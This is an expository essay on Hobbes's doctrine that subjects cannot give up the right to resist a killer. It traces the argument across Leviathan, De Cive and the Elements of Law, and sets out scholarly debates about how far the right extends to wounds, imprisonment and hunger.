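# The Inalienable Right of Self-Preservation and the True Liberties of Hobbes's Subjects

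## What Hobbes's subjects give up and what they keep

The true liberties of subjects, in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy, are the things that subjects may, without injustice, refuse to do even when the sovereign commands them. Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who wrote around the time of the English Civil War (1642–1651), is best known for arguing that people should submit to a government with undivided and unlimited power, because almost any government is better than civil war. He also held that nobody can give away the right to resist an attacker who tries to kill them. From this right and the purpose of government, he derived a list of commands that even an absolute ruler's subjects need not obey. Readers have disputed since his lifetime whether these two positions are consistent. *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes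 that Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, called Hobbes's main work a "Rebell's Catechism".

### Three versions of one theory

Hobbes wrote out his political theory three times. Deborah Baumgold's *Three-Text Edition of Thomas Hobbes's Political Theory* (2017) prints the versions side by side and traces how each grew out of the one before. *The Elements of Law* circulated in manuscript in 1640, with a dedication dated four days after the Short Parliament ended that spring. It defended royal power when doing so was becoming dangerous, and Hobbes fled to Paris after Parliament impeached two of the king's leading supporters later that year. There he reworked the text in Latin as *De Cive* ("On the Citizen"), which came out in a small edition in 1642 and a large one in 1647. *Leviathan*, in English, followed in 1651, after the royalist defeat. Hobbes gave a copy to the exiled Charles II, whom he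 had taught mathematics. The court banned him, and he went home and submitted to the new Commonwealth.

*Leviathan* adds the idea of authorization, by which subjects take the sovereign's actions as their own, and chapter 21, on the liberty of subjects. Both bear on what subjects may refuse. Baumgold connects authorization with the politics of the time, when supporters of the Commonwealth were saying that it represented the people and was therefore sovereign, and Hobbes needed a rival account of representation. *Hobbes's Social Contract*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, finds no explanation of authorization completely satisfying so far. Baumgold's account fits the dates, but it explains why Hobbes wanted a theory of representation better than why he used it to silence complaints against the sovereign. She also thinks chapter 21 was among the last parts he wrote. Its rule that subjects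 owe obedience only as long as the sovereign protects them was convenient for a royalist who now had to live under the winning side.

### The right of nature

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use their own power, as they judge best, to preserve their life. Each person therefore also judges what the right covers. Almost anything might seem necessary to somebody's safety, including taking a neighbour's grain or killing the neighbour, so a right that looks narrow becomes in practice a right to everything, even other people's bodies.

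The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the right of nature as a liberty right. Someone with a liberty right to do something has no duty to act otherwise, but nobody else has a duty to respect that right. A claim right does put a matching duty on someone else. For example, two drivers looking for a parking space on a public street are each at liberty to take the free one, and whoever gets there first does the other no wrong. If one of them has rented the space, she has a claim right to it, and the other has a duty to leave it empty. Hobbes does not use these terms, but his definitions support the classification. He defines a right as a liberty to do something or leave it undone, while a law binds a person to one or the other. Where there is no government, a traveller's right to defend her life puts no duty on a robber to spare it. If he judges that his safety requires her death, he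 has as much right to attack as she has to fight back.

This condition is one of war, for reasons Hobbes gives in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. People are near enough to equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. They quarrel over goods they cannot share. They distrust one another, and the most reasonable defence against someone who may attack is to strike first. They also fight over slights to their reputation. A few people who enjoy conquest for its own sake are enough to make cautious people expand their power too. Hobbes counts a lasting disposition to fight as war, even when nobody is fighting, and compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

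Hobbes changed the role of the right of nature in this argument between versions. In the *Elements*, as Baumgold points out, everyone's right to everything was one of the reasons people without government would be at war. Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* explains the war by psychology and circumstance alone. But in chapter 14 Hobbes brings the right back as the obstacle to peace, because nobody can be secure while everyone else may rightly do whatever they think useful. People must therefore give up some of the right to get out of the war.

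### How a right changes hands

A person who lays down a right loses the liberty of hindering someone else. The giver only "standeth out of his way" and gives the other person no new right, because by nature that person already had a right to everything. Hobbes says the giver renounces a right when he does not care who benefits, and transfers it when he means to benefit someone in particular. In both cases the giver takes on a duty not to hinder, and Hobbes calls hindering afterwards injustice, or "injury". He compares it to absurdity in a debate, because the unjust person voluntarily undoes what he had voluntarily done, just as someone who argues absurdly contradicts his own starting point.

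By this definition, people have only the obligations they have taken on by some act of their own, and someone who has given up no rights cannot commit an injustice in Hobbes's sense, however badly he behaves.

A contract is a mutual transfer of rights, and it is a covenant when at least one party has to trust the other to perform later. Without a power to enforce it, a covenant of mutual trust becomes void on any reasonable suspicion. Reason doesn't require anyone to give up liberty alone, and each person should give up as much as the others do and no more. People give up rights only for some good to themselves, so Hobbes concludes that a promise not to resist a killer is void from the start.

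### A sovereign who promises nothing

Hobbes describes the covenant that creates a government in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. The future subjects make it with one another. Each says to every other, in effect, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or this assembly, on condition that the other does the same. Whoever receives this authority is the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject.

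The sovereign is not a party to the covenant and so cannot break it, which means that subjects cannot claim he has forfeited the right to rule. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that a ruler could not have made a covenant beforehand with the people as a whole, because they become one body only by having a common representative. Separate agreements with each individual would be void as soon as the ruler took power, since any act that a subject complained of as a breach would already be that subject's own act. Hobbes also argues that if some said the ruler had broken the terms and others denied it, there would be no judge to settle the dispute, and they would be back to fighting.

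This fits government by agreement better than government by conquest, which Hobbes considers equally valid. The defeated make their covenant with the victor, so the sovereign seems to be a party to it. Pomona College's notes describe agreement as horizontal and conquest as vertical, and leave open whether the difference is a problem for Hobbes.

Authorization is the other half of the formula. Hobbes explains it in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, through ordinary representatives such as attorneys. The representative is the "actor", and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds is the "author". If the commission is limited, the author is answerable only for what it covers. But a crowd may give a representative authority "without stint", in which case each member owns everything the representative does.

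Chapter 17 leaves some doubt about which of these the subjects gave. They own the sovereign's acts in matters that concern the common peace and safety, which a lawyer might well call a limited commission. Hobbes resolves this in chapter 18 by making the sovereign the judge of what peace and defence require, so the limit remains in the text but only the sovereign can apply it.

Hobbes concludes that a sovereign can harm subjects but cannot wrong them. The subjects have made the sovereign's acts their own, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is accusing himself, and nobody can do himself an injustice. Hobbes applies this to a hard case in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. In the Bible, King David wants the wife of Uriah, one of his soldiers, and orders his general to put Uriah where the fighting is fiercest to get him killed. Hobbes agrees that this was wicked. It violated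 equity, which is part of the law of nature, so David sinned against God, whose subject he was. But David did Uriah no injustice, because Uriah had given David the right to do as he pleased.

Pomona's notes call this shocking and add that Hobbes seems to take it back when he discusses punishment of the innocent in chapter 28. Even taken at face value, the argument shows only that Uriah could not complain of injustice, not that he would have had a duty to go quietly to his death if he had known of the plan.

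### How chapter 21 works out what subjects may refuse

In Hobbes's view, most of the freedom subjects enjoy is freedom to do whatever the law doesn't regulate. They may buy and sell, choose where to live and what to eat, follow a trade and bring up their children as they see fit. The sovereign can reduce this freedom at any time by making a new law. Subjects keep a true liberty even when the sovereign directly commands otherwise, so it must come from something other than the absence of a law.

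Hobbes argues that because all people are free by nature, what subjects owe depends on what they did when they submitted. He admits two kinds of evidence about this, the words they used ("I authorize all his actions" or an equivalent) and the intention behind those words. He infers the intention from their purpose in setting up a sovereign, which was peace among themselves and defence against a common enemy.

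The words of submission bind a subject to little. By authorizing the sovereign's actions, he permits them but does not promise to help carry them out. A subject who says "kill me, or my fellow, if you please" has not said that he will kill himself or his fellow when ordered to. So any duty to carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order must come from the purpose of submission. For Hobbes, subjects are free to refuse such an order unless refusing would frustrate the end for which they created the sovereign.

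Hobbes had worked out most of this in *De Cive*, nine years before *Leviathan*. There he distinguished giving someone the right to command anything from promising to do anything that person commands. The duty to obey follows indirectly, because a right to command would be useless if nobody obeyed. A son may therefore refuse to execute his father, even a guilty one, since others will do it and his refusal does not weaken the ruler's right.

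Chapter 21 thus gives subjects two grounds for refusing a command. Some true liberties rest on reserved rights, which no covenant can transfer, and hold however great the public need. The others rest on the purpose of government and lapse when that purpose requires obedience. A subject may refuse an order to kill himself on both grounds.

Hobbes's cases under reserved rights are these:

- Subjects may refuse to kill, wound or maim themselves, even after a just sentence.
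- They may resist people who assault them, though the sovereign orders them to submit.
- They may disobey an order to go without food, air, medicine or anything else they need to live.
- Suspects need not confess their own crimes without an assurance of pardon.
- People who have already rebelled, or committed a capital crime together, and who expect death for it may join in defending their lives until the sovereign offers them pardon.

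The purpose of government settles the rest, sometimes against the subject:

- Subjects may refuse to kill someone else, or to do another dangerous or dishonourable task, if the refusal does not defeat the purpose of government.
- A man whom the sovereign orders to fight may decline if he sends a capable soldier in his place, and Hobbes makes some allowance for natural fearfulness.
- Volunteers, and men who have taken recruitment money, lose the excuse of fear.
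- Everyone able to bear arms must fight when the defence of the commonwealth needs them all at once.
- Nobody may resist the sovereign's force to protect another person, guilty or innocent, because that would take away the means of protecting everybody.

The believer whose ruler orders him to deny his faith is not on the list. Hobbes deals with him much later, in chapter 42.

In chapter 21, Hobbes does not say who judges whether a refusal to obey frustrates the purpose of government. If the sovereign decides, as chapter 18 suggests, then a ruler could cancel the liberties that depend on that purpose by declaring an emergency, and they would be little safer than the freedom to choose one's diet. If each subject decides, the sovereign would find it hard to raise an army.

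All the true liberties are liberty rights. A man who refuses to fight may be doing no injustice, but the sovereign still has, in Hobbes's words, "right enough to punish his refusal with death". In *De Cive*, too, the ruler never loses the right to kill those who disobey, though a ruler who uses that right unreasonably sins against God.

For Hobbes, subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, because no covenant can give up the right to protect oneself when nobody else can. He defends the right of a person under attack for the same reason. If an enemy captures a subject and offers him life and bodily freedom in return for submission, he may accept, and he then becomes the victor's subject. If the captor keeps him in chains instead, the captive has made no covenant and may escape by any means he can.

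## Resisting someone who comes to kill you

Hobbes develops several of the other reserved rights from the right to resist a killer. He argues for this right in two passages of chapter 14 of *Leviathan*. In one, he explains why people keep some rights whatever they say. In the other, he declares that a covenant not to defend oneself from force by force is always void.

### The argument step by step

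Notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) set out the first passage as a short proof. In wording a little closer to Hobbes's own, it runs:

1. People give up a right only by a voluntary act.
2. Every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it.
3. Nobody could be aiming at a good to themselves in giving up the right to resist people who attack them to take their life.
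4. So no words or other signs count as giving up that right.

The first step follows from Hobbes's view that a right changes hands only by some sign of the owner's will. The second, which appears in all three versions of his theory, sounds like a claim that people are always selfish. Most readers once thought that Hobbes built his ethics on that claim, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as now widely rejected.

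Much depends on what counts as a good. Later in the same chapter Hobbes lists people's motives for making gifts, which include friendship, a reputation for charity, reward in heaven and relief from "the pain of compassion". So a woman who gives money to a beggar because she cannot bear to see him hungry is aiming at a good to herself. Counting so many things as goods makes the second step easier to believe, but it makes the third harder to believe because a person might care enough about one of these goods to die for it. In Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 33*, a student proposed replacing the second step with the narrower claim that nobody voluntarily puts their own life at risk. According to the course notes, this is better than Hobbes's premise but still a very strong claim, since police officers, firefighters and soldiers risk their lives.

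Hobbes also argues that people give up rights only to secure their lives and the means of living without growing weary of life. If a man's words seem to throw that security away, others should suppose that he did not know how the words would be understood, rather than that he meant them. Hobbes is telling listeners how to interpret such a promise, and he isn't forbidding anyone to make it.

Hobbes had stated a similar rule in the *Elements of Law*. When someone expresses two contradictory intentions, one directly and the other only by implication, the listener should go by the direct one and treat the other as a mistake. This rule helps Hobbes here only if the wish for safety is the one expressed directly. But a man who explicitly says he will not fight back might seem to have expressed that intention directly, and ignorance is a poor explanation if he has read chapter 14 and says it anyway.

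### "Kill me" and "I will not resist you"

In the second passage, Hobbes allows people to covenant "unless I do so, or so, kill me", but not "I will not resist you when you come to kill me". The first is permission to kill the speaker, who remains free to run or fight. The second is a promise about how the speaker will behave during the attack.

It isn't obvious what the permission adds without the promise, since everyone already has a right to kill anyone where there is no government. Hobbes argues in *De Cive* that if two enemies agree that one may kill the other for failing to perform by a certain day, they must also have agreed not to kill each other before then. The penalty clause therefore sets the date their truce ends. If the debtor has not performed by then, they are at war again, and in war everything is lawful, including resistance.

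Under a government, the same distinction lets subjects authorize the death penalty without promising to submit to it. Sheridan (2011) stresses in *Resisting the Scaffold* that a criminal who struggles against his execution has still consented to the law that condemns him and does not question the sovereign's authority to carry out the sentence.

Hobbes argues that nobody can promise more than this because people by nature choose the lesser of two evils, and a fight in which they may die is a lesser evil than certain and immediate death. If a robber has cornered a traveller and means to kill her, and resisting gives her one chance in ten of getting away, she loses that chance by standing still and gains nothing.

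The comparison works less well when there is no chance of survival. In *Finkelstein on inalienability* (Pomona College, 2013), Michael Green observes that a prisoner who struggles on the scaffold may only cause the axe to hit him in the back. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a person can either die without resisting or resist and be tortured before dying. In both cases resistance looks like the greater evil.

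Yet Hobbes finds his evidence in executions. He says everyone grants his point, because they lead criminals to execution and to prison with armed men even though the criminals consented to the law. The guards show that nobody relies on the prisoner's word, but not that he has a right to break free. A shopkeeper who locks up at night is not conceding that burglars have a right to her stock. In *De Cive* Hobbes concludes more modestly that the guards are a sign that the contract did not seem enough to hold the prisoner, and a covenant is by definition a promise that somebody trusts.

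Even the modest version needs further support, because a power to enforce covenants normally keeps them valid, and it is not obvious why guards at an execution should count against one. Hobbes's account of motives suggests an answer. He thinks people keep promises mainly because they fear what will follow if they break them. A man about to die can be threatened with little else, and his fear of death gives him a reason to break his promise.

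### From impossibility to purpose

The earlier versions of the theory justify the right differently. In chapter 17 of the *Elements*, Hobbes says in a single clause that a man could not transfer the right of defending his own body. His view of death underlies this claim. He calls death "that terrible enemy of nature" because people expect it to bring the loss of all power and the greatest bodily pain. But when he discusses government, he denies that anyone has a right to resist the sovereign's power to punish, "supposing the not-resistance possible". Covenants bind people only to their utmost endeavour, so resistance here is closer to an excuse for those who cannot help resisting than to a right that everyone keeps.

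*De Cive* develops the idea of impossibility into an argument. Anyone can become so afraid that the approaching harm seems the greatest of evils. A man this afraid flees or fights by natural necessity, and no contract can oblige him to do the impossible. Hobbes describes the people this excuses as those who "are not stout [brave] enough to bear" death or wounds. But he says in the same paragraph that no contract obliges anyone not to resist. If inability is the reason, it's hard to see why the rule should cover a brave man who could stand still if he chose.

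Impossibility doesn't usually cancel a promise in *De Cive* either. Someone who promised a thing that seemed possible, and later finds that it isn't, must still do as much as he can. By that rule, a terrified man would have to try his best not to resist the killer. Hobbes could reply that everyone knows beforehand that the attempt would fail, and that a promise to do something known to be impossible is not a covenant. But the brave man is then a problem again, because nobody knows beforehand that his attempt would fail.

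*De Cive* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Hobbes writes that people sometimes need to say "kill me if I fail", but they never need to promise not to resist. Without a government, the other party can kill someone who breaks the agreement by right of war. Under a government, only the sovereign may put people to death, and he needs subjects to promise only that they will not defend others from him, not that they will take their own punishment patiently.

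In *Leviathan* Hobbes keeps the arguments about the guards and the lesser evil but leaves out the remark about stoutness. He relies much more on the purpose people could have in giving up rights. He had already written in the *Elements* that the extent of submission "must appear from the end, namely security", but there he was mainly showing how much power the sovereign receives. In *Leviathan* he also uses this purpose to determine which rights subjects keep, whether they are brave or timid.

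### Why the promise fails

Hobbes's texts contain more than one explanation of why a promise not to resist is void. It may be void because resistance is psychologically inevitable, because nobody could rely on the promise, or because making it defeats the purpose of making promises.

The case for inevitability is strongest in *De Cive*. Gorham's *Hobbes and evil* quotes its comparison of people avoiding death to a stone moving downward, and adds that Hobbes presumed a man who kills himself to be out of his mind. Herbert's *Fear of Death* (1994) likewise says that fear is, for Hobbes, the most irresistible of the self-interested passions. People can fear things they know nothing about, but they can desire only what they have some knowledge of.

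Hobbes says other things that fit badly with this. In the *Elements* he writes that people do not think life worth having if they must endure scorn. *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2011) points out that he also says the fear of damnation is greater than the fear of violent death, so a martyr may fear damnation more than the executioner.

Some scholars have concluded that Hobbes needed to strengthen the fear of death. Ahrensdorf (2000), in *The Fear of Death and the Longing for Immortality*, examines Hobbes's argument that political institutions can ensure this fear controls people's destabilizing hopes. McClure (2016) goes further, arguing that Hobbes contradicted himself deliberately to make people more afraid of death than they naturally are, by weakening both the belief in an afterlife and the desire for eternal fame. If either interpretation is right, a state can strengthen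 the fear of death and other passions can overcome it, so the fear is not as inevitable as a stone's fall and the right to resist needs another basis.

Susanne Sreedhar offers one in *Hobbes on Resistance* (2010), a book-length defence of the view that Hobbes had a coherent theory of what subjects may resist. She thinks the claim that reason must always see death as the greatest evil is overstated. In her view, it is enough that nobody can reasonably expect people to master an urge as powerful as the urge to avoid death. She explains the right to resist by three principles about covenants, which Martinich quotes in a review of the book.

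Suppose Ruth and Tom make a covenant where there is no government. Ruth gives Tom seed grain in the spring, and Tom promises to repay her after the harvest. He adds that if he fails, she may kill him, and that he will not resist.

- **Reasonable expectations.** A covenant is valid when all the parties have good reason to count on one another's performance, and otherwise it is void. Ruth has already handed over the grain, so only Tom's performance is in question. She may well expect him to repay her, since he will want grain again next year. She can't expect him to keep still when she comes at him with an axe.
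- **Fidelity.** Nobody can transfer a right if the transfer undermines the purpose for which they are making it. Tom wanted the grain so that he could eat and stay alive. Giving up the defence of his life works against that.
- **Necessity.** People transfer only the rights that the purpose of the covenant requires. Ruth wants her grain back, and the threat of death gives Tom a reason to return it. She can make that threat whether or not he promises to submit.

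On all three principles the promise not to resist drops out, while the promise to repay and the permission to kill remain.

If the details change, some of the principles may no longer rule out the promise. If Tom were known for keeping his word at any cost, Ruth might reasonably expect him to stand still, and then only fidelity and necessity would rule out the promise. If Ruth were frail and Tom strong, permission to kill him might be no use to her unless he also promised not to resist, so necessity would no longer rule out that promise. Hobbes would perhaps answer that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or with allies. He has a better answer where there is a sovereign, because the sovereign commands armed men and can carry out a sentence without the prisoner's help.

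Fidelity therefore gives the most stable explanation and the one closest to the wording of *Leviathan*. Green prefers the explanation from reliance. He suspects Hobbes was trying to say that such covenants are almost always void, because the other party will almost always reasonably suspect that the promiser won't perform. This is more plausible than inevitability, and it explains the guards well. But Hobbes wrote "always", and Green's "almost always" leaves an unusually trustworthy person without the right.

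### People who would gain by giving up the right

Fidelity has its own difficulty, since people can sometimes protect their lives by giving up the right to defend them. Suppose a man with a sword tells his prisoner to give up her right of self-defence or die on the spot. If she gives it up, she lives, at least for now, so she is plainly aiming at a good to herself, namely her security. In *A puzzle about Hobbes on self-defense*, Claire Finkelstein (2001) uses this case against the third step of Hobbes's proof, arguing that there seem to be many situations in which a person would benefit by abandoning the right.

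In Green's reconstruction, Hobbes can escape the problem by looking ahead to the next attack. When the swordsman comes back, the prisoner will see that resisting is better for her, so she will resist. The swordsman can foresee this, so he has no reason to spare her in return for her promise. This argument assumes that people do what is best for them at each moment, regardless of what they decided earlier.

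Finkelstein thinks Hobbes cannot consistently make that assumption. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* he answers the "Foole", who holds that it is sometimes reasonable for people to break a covenant for their own benefit. On her interpretation, his answer requires people to stick to plans that were rational to make, even when another course would now serve them better. A prisoner who reasoned like that could make a believable promise not to resist. Finkelstein concludes that Hobbes must keep the answer to the Foole and give up his argument for the right. She would instead defend the right as the main protection that people making the social contract might think they have against an all-powerful sovereign.

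Green denies any conflict. He reads the answer to the Foole as a rule of thumb that breaking covenants is usually unwise because nobody can be sure of getting away with it. That advice has much less force for someone who will die if she keeps her word. Hobbes's own examples also suggest a simpler reply, that the swordsman can ask for a ransom or service instead. Hobbes regards promises of both as valid even when made in fear of death, and the prisoner can keep them and live.

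Other cases involve people who value something more than survival. Besides martyrs, Green mentions defendants who refused to enter a plea so that their families would keep the estate, even though jailers would press them under heavy weights for refusing (*peine forte et dure*). He later doubted how much his examples prove. Martyrs believe that God will raise them from the dead and reward them. In the other cases, the person is going to die anyway and is choosing only how, which differs from giving up a chance to live much longer.

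This reply doesn't cover a parent who would otherwise survive. Sreedhar discusses a mother who covenants to die in exchange for the release of her kidnapped daughter. The mother understands what her words mean and may have no hope of heaven, but she wants her child to live. Hobbes counts relief from the pain of compassion as a motive for giving, so he can hardly deny that she aims at something she considers good.

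Martinich doubts that the example satisfies Sreedhar's own principle of reasonable expectations, and asks what reason there is to expect "a fiend who would kidnap a child" to keep his word. The doubt is fair if the mother has to die first, because she then can't check that he has released the girl. But that would be a fault in the kidnapper's promise, and Hobbes's argument was supposed to show a fault in the mother's.

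Suppose instead that the kidnapper releases the girl first. He has then performed his side of the bargain, and the mother is like a prisoner of war whose captor has trusted him to pay his ransom later. Hobbes says that the prisoner must pay. But the mother already has what she wanted and has every reason to run, so a sensible kidnapper would not have released the girl just because the mother gave her word. Whoever performs first has to trust someone with a strong motive to cheat. That would make most such bargains void for lack of assurance, though perhaps not one in which the kidnapper had excellent reason to believe the mother.

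Hobbes has another reason not to treat her promise like a promise to pay a ransom. He says people may covenant out of fear to do whatever they might lawfully do without a covenant, and he defines a law of nature as a rule that forbids people to do what destroys their own lives. If letting herself die breaks that law, she cannot have a duty to do it. This would settle the case, but only by condemning her sacrifice, which many readers will be unwilling to do.

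It seems better to limit the claim about purpose. Hobbes says that people give up rights only for security, but by his own account they also give them up as gifts, out of friendship, pity or a desire for reputation. The claim is much more convincing for the covenant that sets up a government, which Hobbes thinks people make to escape violent death. It would be strange for them to add a promise to let the sovereign kill them without a struggle, and the sovereign doesn't need one. So the argument can show that subjects keep the right to resist a ruler who comes to kill them, even if it fails for a few private bargains like the mother's.

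The mother can also save her daughter without giving up any right. The right to resist is a liberty, so she may choose not to use it. If the kidnapper frees the girl and then comes to kill the mother, she can choose to stand still, and she can change her mind at the last moment without doing him an injustice.

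## Resisting wounds, imprisonment and hunger

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that nobody can give up the right to resist a killer, then immediately adds that "the same may be said of wounds, and chains, and imprisonment". People often survive these, so either the right protects something besides life, or it lets people act against dangers to life well before anyone tries to kill them.

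Hobbes gives three reasons why people also keep the right to resist wounds and imprisonment. First, a person gains nothing by submitting to them herself, though she does gain by letting the sovereign wound or imprison others, as when jailing a burglar makes the whole street safer. Second, someone who sees men coming at him with force can't tell whether they mean to kill him. Third, the security for which people give up rights includes the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it".

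Of these reasons, only the uncertainty about what the attackers intend depends on a danger of death. The others would apply even if everyone knew that the attackers meant only to break the man's arm. Later in the chapter, Hobbes says that avoiding death, wounds and imprisonment is the only purpose of laying down any right. He does not say there that people avoid wounds and prison for fear of dying.

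However, Hobbes's argument from the lesser evil fits prison badly. A man who fights the arresting officers to avoid a year in prison is not risking death to escape certain death, and if death is the greatest evil, he would usually do better to go quietly. This doesn't disprove the right, since people may have a liberty that they would be unwise to use, but the case for resisting prison has to rest on Hobbes's other reasons.

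### Living and living well

In chapter 21, Hobbes lets subjects keep their food, air, medicine and anything else they need to survive. He goes further in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*. Under his tenth law of nature, when people make peace, nobody may insist on keeping a right that he would not let everyone else keep. Hobbes says that people need to keep some rights, such as governing their own bodies, enjoying air, water and motion, and having "ways to go from place to place". He also includes everything else without which a person cannot live, "or not live well".

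This passage seems to support a wide right, since prison takes away motion and ways to go from place to place. But the law is about fairness between the people making peace. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that a covenant not to resist force is void, but he doesn't say the same here about a covenant giving up one of the things on the list.

Hobbes is even more generous when he writes about the purpose of government. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he includes the desire for "commodious living", meaning a life with some comforts, among the passions that incline people to peace. In *De Cive*, he writes that people set up governments to live as delightfully as the human condition allows. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he makes the safety of the people the sovereign's duty, and by safety he means not just "a bare preservation" but also all the other contentments that people can get by lawful work without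 harming the commonwealth.

Hobbes derives some of the true liberties from the purpose of government, but the purpose he uses in chapter 21 is only peace and defence. The richer purpose in chapter 30 therefore does not give subjects more to defend. It sets a duty for which the sovereign answers to God alone. If a foolish tax ruins a farmer, the sovereign may have failed in that duty, but the farmer has no right to keep the money. Hobbes regards taxes as the wages of those who hold the public sword.

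In Chapter 27, *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, Hobbes says that only fear of bodily hurt can justify breaking the law, and then only when the person sees no other way to escape it. Someone under attack may kill to defend "his life or limbs" if the law cannot come to his help in time. But a man who avenges an insult because he fears that others will despise him and insult him too commits a crime, since the hurt he fears is "not corporeal, but fantastical". Fear of losing one's reputation therefore does not justify breaking the law, though some people might find life as wearisome without their reputation as without a leg.

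### Taking food in a famine

In the same chapter, Hobbes totally excuses a man who takes food by force or stealth in a great famine because he cannot get it by money or charity. He also totally excuses someone who snatches another man's sword to defend his own life. For Hobbes, a total excuse means that there was no crime, because only something that removes the obligation of the law can excuse an act completely.

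Hobbes's reason is the one he has just given for a man who breaks the law under threat of immediate death. No law can oblige anyone to abandon his own preservation. Even if a law could, the man would reason that he will die now if he obeys and later if he disobeys, so disobeying gains him time.

Nobody is attacking the starving man, so the right covers the means of life as well as defence against violence. It is still only a liberty right, so it doesn't oblige a baker to let him take bread. Hobbes does not say whether the baker may fight to keep it. If the baker needs the bread to survive, his own right of self-preservation presumably lets him. If he has plenty, keeping it from the starving man breaks the fifth law of nature in chapter 15, which requires people to accommodate themselves to others. Hobbes holds that someone who keeps things he doesn't need, when others need them to live, is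 to blame for the fighting that follows.

Some early readers worried about how much this allowed. Pomona College's *Hobbes's moral philosophy* quotes a critic who agreed that a starving man may take enough meat for one meal, but not that he may steal an ox. Hobbes's reasoning largely supports that limit, because one meal removes the immediate danger of death. It supports the limit less clearly in a long famine, when the man may have good reason to expect no food next week.

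Pomona College's *Material necessity* (2013) quotes a broader objection from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. He feared that property would be "laid open to other men's necessities", which only the needy person could judge. Hobbes could answer that a court can examine the thief's need afterwards. He also offers a way to make such thefts rarer in chapter 30, where he says that the law, rather than private charity, should provide for people whom an unavoidable accident has left unable to work. He adds that the able-bodied should be made to work and that the laws should encourage trades that employ them. Where the law does feed the poor, a hungry man can preserve himself without stealing, so he can no longer use hunger as an excuse for theft. A sovereign who wants to protect the baker's property therefore has a reason to pay for poor relief.

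### A son ordered to kill his father

A son whose ruler orders him to execute his father faces neither starvation nor attack, at least until he refuses. In *De Cive*, Hobbes allows him to refuse both because someone else could carry out the execution and because, he says, a son would rather die than live infamous and hated by the whole world. The general argument is that nobody can be bound to will his own death, still less to do something worse to him than death.

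This is hard to reconcile with chapter 2 of the same book, where Hobbes calls death the greatest evil to nature. Perhaps he means that death is the worst thing for people in general, while a particular person can think something else worse. In that chapter he also releases people from any covenant to accuse someone whose ruin would leave the accuser "a bitter life", so he recognised that a person can survive and still lose what made life worth living.

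Yet the son's case may not prove much about the reserved rights. If he were the only person able to carry out the sentence, he could still refuse on the ground that some things are worse than death, but his refusal would weaken the ruler's power to punish. Hobbes does not say which consideration would take priority. When he returns to dishonourable orders in chapter 21, he leaves out the argument about things worse than death and asks only whether refusing would frustrate the purpose of government.

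### Ten years in a safe prison

Hobbes's readers disagree about what unites these passages, and a modern example shows how they differ. Suppose a court sentences Clare to ten years in prison for fraud. The prison is clean and safe, with decent food, a doctor and family visits, and the state has abolished execution and torture. May Clare fight the officers who come for her, or escape later, without injustice?

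On what Martinich calls the standard explanation, people keep the right to avoid wounds and prison because these are likely to lead to death. This reading is instrumental, since it treats the wider right as a means of staying alive. History gives it some support. There were no antibiotics in Hobbes's time, so a wound could easily become infected and kill. Prison was often a step towards execution, as it was for Sir Walter Raleigh, the Earl of Strafford, Archbishop Laud and Charles I. But these were all political prisoners. In chapter 21, Hobbes also mentions the man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of prison, and a debtor did not expect to be executed.

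If the right to resist depends on the danger of death, Clare has almost no grounds to resist. She knows what the officers intend because the judge read out the sentence. She would regain the right if she were diabetic and the guards withheld her insulin.

Martinich rests his case on the claim that it is not rational to count on surviving a wound or imprisonment, rather than on the historical danger. He compares this with Hobbes's advice to the Foole about breaking covenants. On this argument, Clare might keep the right to resist even in a good prison, because she would be trusting guards with her life for ten years. But people reasonably trust surgeons and ships' captains with their lives, and if Clare can't rely on the guards to keep her alive, she can hardly count on surviving a fight with them.

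The instrumental reading gives the right a single basis and a narrow scope, which suits a defender of absolute government. But it makes most of Hobbes's reasons in chapter 14 unnecessary. It also has the odd implication that if a state punished thieves by having a surgeon remove a hand under anaesthetic, a thief would have no right to resist, because he would be in very little danger of dying. Hobbes lets subjects defend their limbs and refuse to maim themselves, and it is hard to believe that he would have denied them this because the surgery was safe.

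According to Martinich, Sreedhar thinks people can accept wounds or imprisonment without being in danger of death, so she doesn't derive the rights to resist them from the right of self-preservation. If she is right, those rights must protect something else, and Hobbes's own words suggest it is a life that the person is not weary of. This broad reading easily explains why the thief may defend his hand. It also allows Clare to run or fight at any time during the ten years, though the state may still chase her and lock her up again.

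It is hard to say how far this right extends. Some prisoners settle into prison life and others despair. If Clare's right depends on whether she is weary of life, only she can judge, and Hale's complaint about the hungry thief applies to her too. If the right covers anything that prevents people from living well, a heavy tax or a ban on someone's trade might justify resistance, but Hobbes leaves such things to the sovereign. Martinich suspects that Sreedhar wants a wide range of rights in order to include a right to rebel. Gutnick Allen (2016) thinks Hobbes's account of crime gives strong reasons to reject that right. The broad reading is easier to defend if it adopts the limit in chapter 27 and covers only harm to the body, confinement, and the loss of what the body needs.

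Petrakis (2019), in *Punishment, Self-Defence, and Madness in Hobbes's Leviathan*, agrees that the right as Hobbes states it extends to most punishments. But he thinks Hobbes's reasons support only a right to resist death and extreme suffering, and that Hobbes included other punishments because in his day they were likely to involve one or the other. Petrakis proposes narrowing the right accordingly, so that criminals would have no right to resist punishment in a state that forbids execution and torture.

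Petrakis narrows the right partly to save the commonwealth. Almost every subject will commit a punishable offence at some time, and if they all resisted punishment, a single offence could lead to escalating violence between subject and state. People without a government would foresee this and might rather go on facing disorganised rivals than one day fight a powerful sovereign.

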